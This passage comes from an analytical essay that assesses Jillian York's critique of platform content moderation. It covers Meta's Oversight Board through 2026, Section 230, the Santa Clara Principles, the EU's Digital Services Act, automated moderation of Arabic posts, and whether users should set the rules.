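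Other changes are easier to see. Since 2024, when Meta acts against a post, it has told the user which policy they allegedly broke. Users can now explain the context when they appeal, and in February 2024 about 80 percent of the more than 7 million appeals under the hateful conduct rules included an explanation. Users whose first offense is not severe can avoid a penalty by taking a short lesson, and nearly 3 million people started one over three months in early 2025. When the Board was new, York and Kayyali answered "no" to the question of whether it would bring real changes to Facebook's policies. That answer now looks too negative, at least for procedure.

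In a 2022 review, David Wong and Luciano Floridi credited the Board with making moderation more transparent, prompting reform through its advice and being willing to overrule Meta. They said its weaknesses included limited jurisdiction and impact, and Meta's control over how far a ruling applies to other posts. The Board's later record fits this assessment quite well. Meta has been most willing to improve notices and appeals, and more reluctant to publish information that outsiders could use to check its work.

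### The January 2025 changes

In January 2025 Meta dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). It also stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations and said its automated systems would focus on content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no examples or error rates. Meta also began replacing independent fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts.

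Meta did not need the Board's permission for any of this. The Board responded in April with 17 recommendations. One asked Meta to identify how the new rules might harm LGBTQ people, reduce the risks and report every six months. Another asked it to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hateful conduct policy. Meta said in June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of both. Its table of responses, *Oversight Board recommendations*, still listed them that way in August 2026, which seems too long to spend deciding whether to delete one word.

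Meta asked the Board which factors to weigh in expanding Community Notes abroad, and the Board accepted the request in November 2025. Meta had already chosen the policy, so the Board was advising only on how to carry it out. It recommended caution and said that Meta should leave out some countries where notes could increase the risk of harm. By September 2026 Meta was planning a test in 16 Latin American countries. The Board saw benefits for free expression but again warned of risks, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026).

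These events support York's doubts better than anything in the 2021 assessment. The Board can correct Meta for misapplying a rule and can criticize the rule itself, but Zuckerberg can still change the rules for billions of people without asking the Board.

### Elections, accounts and money in 2026

The Board's work on elections shows that "implemented" can mean little in practice. In 2023 the Board asked Meta for a way to measure its efforts to protect elections, and in June 2025 Meta said it had built one. The five-year report called this a positive step, although the Board had not yet seen the system in use. By October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) was complaining that Meta still published no figures showing whether its election work was effective. Meta had just wrongly removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterm elections. It had also restricted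 the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, under its fraud rules during the country's election.

The Board has gained some say over account bans, which matter most to York's argument about deplatforming. For its first five years it mainly reviewed individual posts, so it offered little to ordinary people who lost a whole account. Its first ruling on a permanent ban, in June 2026, concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had threatened a journalist. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* agrees with the ban but criticizes Meta's unclear rules, its delays and the lack of a fixed suspension as a milder option. On 2 December the Board announced another case, about an account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture (Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts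 To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026)). Meta referred both cases, and the owner of the second account had not appealed, so they are little evidence of whether someone whom Meta has wrongly banned could get a hearing.

The Board's long-term future is uncertain. Meta committed in 2024 to provide at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Quartz (2026). In May 2026 the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced more money to keep it running through 2028 but didn't give the amount (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Platformer put it at $13 million, less than half of one year's funding under the earlier deal, according to techyes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). According to the same item, Meta had already cut the Board's funding that year and may end it after 2028.

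The legal scholar Evelyn Douek had described this weakness two years earlier in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024). She accepts that the Board has become meaningfully independent and has brought about real reforms. But its authority lasts only as long as Meta consents to it. The trust prevents Meta from taking money back after a ruling it dislikes, but the company doesn't have to add more.

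## What would York put in place of rule by company executives?

In the January 2021 essay, York asks for more competition between platforms, and wants the existing ones to be open about their decisions, correct their mistakes and follow international human rights standards. York doesn't propose a better board, and executives would still write the rules. But users could learn what the rules were, challenge a decision and, if that failed, move to another platform.

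### Competition and Section 230

York blames Facebook's "acquisitions and unhindered growth" for leaving its users with almost no alternatives. If they had a good one, Facebook would have more reason to treat them well. York wanted the Biden administration to focus on creating the conditions for competition, but didn't name a specific policy. Blocking mergers would be an obvious one, given the complaint about acquisitions. That would stop Facebook from buying its next competitor, but users still couldn't take their contacts with them to another service.

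Politicians from both parties were then calling to repeal or amend Section 230. York thought repeal would achieve neither of the things they wanted. It probably wouldn't have forced Twitter to take down Trump's tweets, and it wouldn't stop companies from removing posts they dislike, because the First Amendment protects that choice.

York also expected repeal to do harm. If users can sue a platform over what it hosts, but rarely over what it deletes, the platform will delete posts when in doubt. York said, for example, that Facebook's lawyers might find anti-fascist posts too risky while the Trump administration was attacking antifa. Repeal would also hinder Facebook's competitors, presumably because they would find the lawsuits harder to afford.

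York bases this prediction on how platforms behave where they already fear liability. US law punishes material support for terrorist groups, and York blames that law for the removal of evidence of Syrian war crimes and of posts arguing against terrorists. The 2019 EFF post by York and Corynne McSherry gives an example closer to Section 230. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, a sex-trafficking law that made an exception to the liability shield. Facebook responded with a policy on sexual solicitation that York and McSherry called "essentially a honeypot for trolls". If one exception had that effect, York is probably right about full repeal. The argument is weaker against narrower laws, because a duty to explain each removal, for example, gives a company no new reason to remove anything.

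### Numbers, notice and appeal

York's main demand of the companies is that they follow the Santa Clara Principles, which a coalition of organizations and academics, including EFF, drew up in May 2018. Under the original version, as summarized in the Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*, companies should publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend. They should tell everyone what they prohibit, tell each affected user the reason for a removal or suspension, and offer an appeal.

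According to Techdirt's *Rights Groups Demand Facebook Set Up Real Due Process Around Content Moderation*, rights groups made more detailed demands in a letter to Facebook. They wanted each notice to identify the post, cite the clause it broke and explain how the company had found and judged it. They also wanted appeals to be heard by someone who took no part in the first decision. The 2019 post goes further, proposing that, except in urgent cases, the company should warn users before removing a post and leave it up until any appeal is over. This would help someone announcing a protest for the next day, but it would also give harassers a reason to appeal every time.

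Most large platforms endorsed the Santa Clara Principles in 2019, but only Reddit implemented them in full, according to the consultation report on the principles. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter fell well short. Endorsing the principles was easy, and nobody could penalize a company for ignoring them. The coalition published a second version in 2021 after consulting more than 50 organizations and individuals, partly because allies abroad thought the first had missed important issues. Under the new version, companies should automate removals only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process, but unless outsiders can check, the company itself judges whether its confidence is high enough.

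The principles mostly concern procedure. York turns to international human rights standards for the content of the rules. The usual test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and has three parts. A restriction on speech must be clear and accessible, serve a legitimate aim such as public order or the rights of others, and be necessary for that aim, using the least intrusive means. The Oversight Board found that a secret list of banned organizations fails the first part.

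Elsewhere the test settles less than York seems to hope. Chu calls the Board's use of human rights law "inconsistent and superficial" in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, a January 2026 comparison of the Board with EU law. The Board accepted a warning screen over a video of a wounded person in Sudan but rejected one over a picture of a dead body in Ukraine, and did not reconcile the two rulings. When it upheld a ban on blackface, it acknowledged that human rights law could also support the opposite result. Human rights standards can make executives give better reasons for their decisions, but someone still has to choose between plausible readings of those standards.

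### What governments should do

York and Kayyali wanted governments to force companies to disclose more about how they operate. They also wanted laws requiring algorithm audits and human rights impact assessments, which study how a company's decisions affect people's rights. They did not want governments to tell platforms "exactly how to do content moderation". Turkey had copied NetzDG, a German law on illegal posts, and used it to censor the political opposition. They wrote that governments in much of the world would happily censor far more than Facebook does.

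This is a sensible line, but governments can get around it. A state that can order an audit may also be able to choose the auditor and use the results to ask why a platform is leaving dissidents alone. York and Kayyali don't say who should do the auditing. States can also influence moderation without passing a law. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story, quotes Ashraf Zeitoon, Facebook's former policy chief for the Middle East and North Africa, as saying of Israeli agencies' takedown requests, "They flood our system". Compulsory disclosure could do the most good here, by showing which governments ask for removals and how often they succeed.

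The coalition behind the Santa Clara Principles was warier of legislation, and its *A Note to Regulators* tells states not to turn the principles directly into legal mandates. A disclosure law could follow that advice if legislators drafted it separately from the principles and kept it narrow. But only Reddit voluntarily complied in full, so York and Kayyali had good reason to want some compulsion.

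The European Union has gone further with its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Platforms must give specific reasons for restricting a post and run an internal complaints system. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an out-of-court dispute body. National regulators check these bodies' independence and expertise, certify them for five years, and can withdraw the certificate. According to Chu, the bodies must review every eligible complaint, whereas the Oversight Board chooses only a few.

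Chu thinks the dispute bodies have a better claim to legitimacy than the Board because elected legislators created the system after public consultation. But their decisions don't bind the platforms, which only have to engage in good faith. The bodies also don't have to publish their decisions or invite public comment, and unlike the Board, they don't recommend policy changes. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, has ties to Meta. It hears disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, started with money from the Oversight Board's trust, and has a former Board official as its chief executive.

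Most importantly for York's argument, the dispute bodies apply the platform's own terms as well as national law. So European voters have some control over the complaints procedure, but Meta still writes most of the rules the bodies apply.

Social media councils might change that. York and Kayyali describe them as bodies that bring together several groups with a stake in moderation, and say that "perhaps" they are the answer. They had also wondered whether the Oversight Board could grow into an outside body for several platforms, but thought it had not yet made the case. Of the options on York's list, a council with power over the rules would replace executives most directly. It is also the least developed option, with no account of who would choose the members or make companies obey them. A council for the whole industry might also work against competition. Chu cites Evelyn Douek's warning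 about the "cartelization of content decisions", in which platforms converge on the same removals. Someone banned under common rules would gain little by switching platforms.

### Automated moderation, from temporary to permanent

When the pandemic cut the number of human moderators in spring 2020, YouTube, Twitter and Facebook relied more on automated moderation, the use of software to find, rank or remove posts. York and McSherry (2020), in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, accepted this only as an emergency measure. They credited YouTube for issuing strikes only when it had high confidence that a video broke its rules, and Twitter for limiting itself to temporary suspensions. But they wanted the companies to commit immediately to restoring and expanding human review after the crisis, because emergency measures often stay in place after the emergency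 ends.

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (July 2026), York and McSherry called automation "a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech online" and asked under what conditions companies should use it. In 2020 they had written that it "doesn't work at scale", but they now acknowledged that it could process far more content than humans and might improve moderation. It can spare badly paid moderators from looking at horrific material, although the people who train the models face something similar. Models might also become more accurate over time, but York and McSherry think it is too early to tell.

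The second of the two posts has eight recommendations. York and McSherry address the first six mainly to companies and the last two to lawmakers:

1. Use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them.
2. Disclose when and how automation plays a part in decisions.
3. Audit automated systems regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data, in conflict zones and against vulnerable groups.
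4. Let users appeal and explain the context, and have human moderators decide the appeals promptly.
5. Regularly assess how moderation affects human rights, and publish the results.
6. Audit outside vendors regularly against the same principles.
7. Don't pass laws that require automated moderation, whether openly or in effect.
8. Don't dictate technical or design choices in order to favor or disfavor particular expression.

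Human appeals are probably the most expensive item. At two minutes each, having people review the 7 million hateful conduct appeals that Meta received in February 2024 would take about 233,000 hours, roughly a month's work for 1,500 people. Meta can afford this, though two minutes isn't long for a post in an unfamiliar dialect. A small competitor would get fewer appeals but would still need reviewers for each language its users write in. A legal duty to offer human appeals could therefore entrench the largest firms, which is one of York's objections to changing Section 230. The 2019 post avoids part of this problem by letting small platforms for particular communities moderate more aggressively, provided users have other places to go.

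### The 77 percent figure

York and McSherry begin their second post with a statistic from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. They write that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. The number comes from an internal Facebook report, but the Associated Press story attributes the mistakes to human moderators. Taken literally, both versions would mean that Facebook acted against three-quarters of all harmless Arabic posts, which can't be right. The figure presumably means that 77 percent of the Arabic posts flagged as terrorist content were harmless.

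The post also gets two dates wrong, though neither mistake affects its recommendations. It puts the leak in 2020, but ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021) says the documents were written in late 2020, and news organizations began publishing stories about them in October 2021. The post also dates the first Santa Clara Principles to 2020, although York and McSherry discussed them in a 2019 post.

Whether people or software made the errors matters much more. According to MPR News, many of Facebook's Arabic moderators were Moroccans who struggled with the language's 30 or so dialects, and some relied on Google Translate. If they produced the 77 percent, sending appeals to similar moderators would not help much. The same story reports that Facebook admitted error in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed, so appeals did correct many mistakes. But a good appeal needs a reviewer who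 understands the post, and a model that handles the dialect well may soon be more accurate than a moderator who doesn't know it. The case for a human reviewer would then depend on having someone answerable for the decision.

The European civil society organization ECNL warns in *Algorithmic gatekeepers* that most platforms use ready-made large language models instead of building their own, so a handful of models now shape what people can say on many sites. This is a problem for York's faith in competition, because even if two platforms give the same model different rules, a model that misreads Maghrebi Arabic on one will probably misread it on the other. The vendor audits that York and McSherry call for would help find such errors. ECNL also sees good uses for these models, such as explaining decisions and speeding up appeals.

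### An illustration: one deleted post

Suppose a teacher in Nablus posts an invitation in Arabic to a peaceful Friday vigil for the al-Aqsa mosque, and Facebook's software removes it the day before the vigil as terrorist content. This example is invented, but in 2021 Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa after confusing the mosque with a terrorist group.

With notice, she would learn which rule she had supposedly broken and that software had made the decision. She could then reword the invitation or contest the removal, but the post would still be down. A human reviewer who knew her dialect could restore it on appeal, if they got to it before Friday. Facebook would still hire the reviewer and decide how long she waited. Auditors might find that the software often mistakes religious names for terrorist ones, which could protect thousands of other people. Their findings would come too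 late for her vigil, and Facebook could choose whether to fix the software unless the law required it to. She could publish the invitation at once on a rival platform, but the people she wanted to invite might not see it there.

If she had also praised a speaker whose party is on Facebook's list of dangerous organizations, the notice would be accurate, the reviewer would correctly reject her appeal, and the audit would record no error. If she thinks the party doesn't belong on the list, she can only leave Facebook, and another American platform may well ban the same party for fear of the same US laws.

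### Should users decide?

Despite its headline, York's January 2021 essay doesn't describe a way for users to decide what counts as free speech online. Its remedies give users information, a chance to appeal and other platforms to move to. A company might change its rules if enough people left, but a persecuted minority is rarely large enough to put that kind of pressure on Facebook.

The 2019 EFF post comes closer to the headline. York and McSherry suggest that instead of banning nudity, a platform could let adults turn it on or off in their settings and share those settings with their communities. Users would decide, but only about what they see themselves. A filter works well for nudity because people who don't want to see it can avoid it, but it doesn't help someone whose home address a stranger has posted.

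A platform needs a common rule for posts that can hurt people who never see them, but users disagree about what it should be. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the Palestine-Israel conflict, and asked ten Arab annotators to judge each one. About 60 percent of the annotators saw no violation of Facebook's rules, and 71 percent thought the posts needed no moderation. Better appeals could restore posts that were deleted without breaking the rules. But the gap between the two figures suggests that some annotators disagreed with the rules themselves, because they thought a post broke them and should still have stayed up.

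The study doesn't show how often Facebook gets Arabic posts wrong, because users supplied the deleted posts and may have picked the ones they found most unfair. Everyone asked to judge the posts was Arab, and Israeli users might have judged many of them differently. A vote of all Facebook's users could leave both groups under rules chosen by people who know little about the conflict. York's appeal to human rights standards guards against that, since rights protect people from majorities as well as from executives, but it also means York doesn't want users to decide everything.
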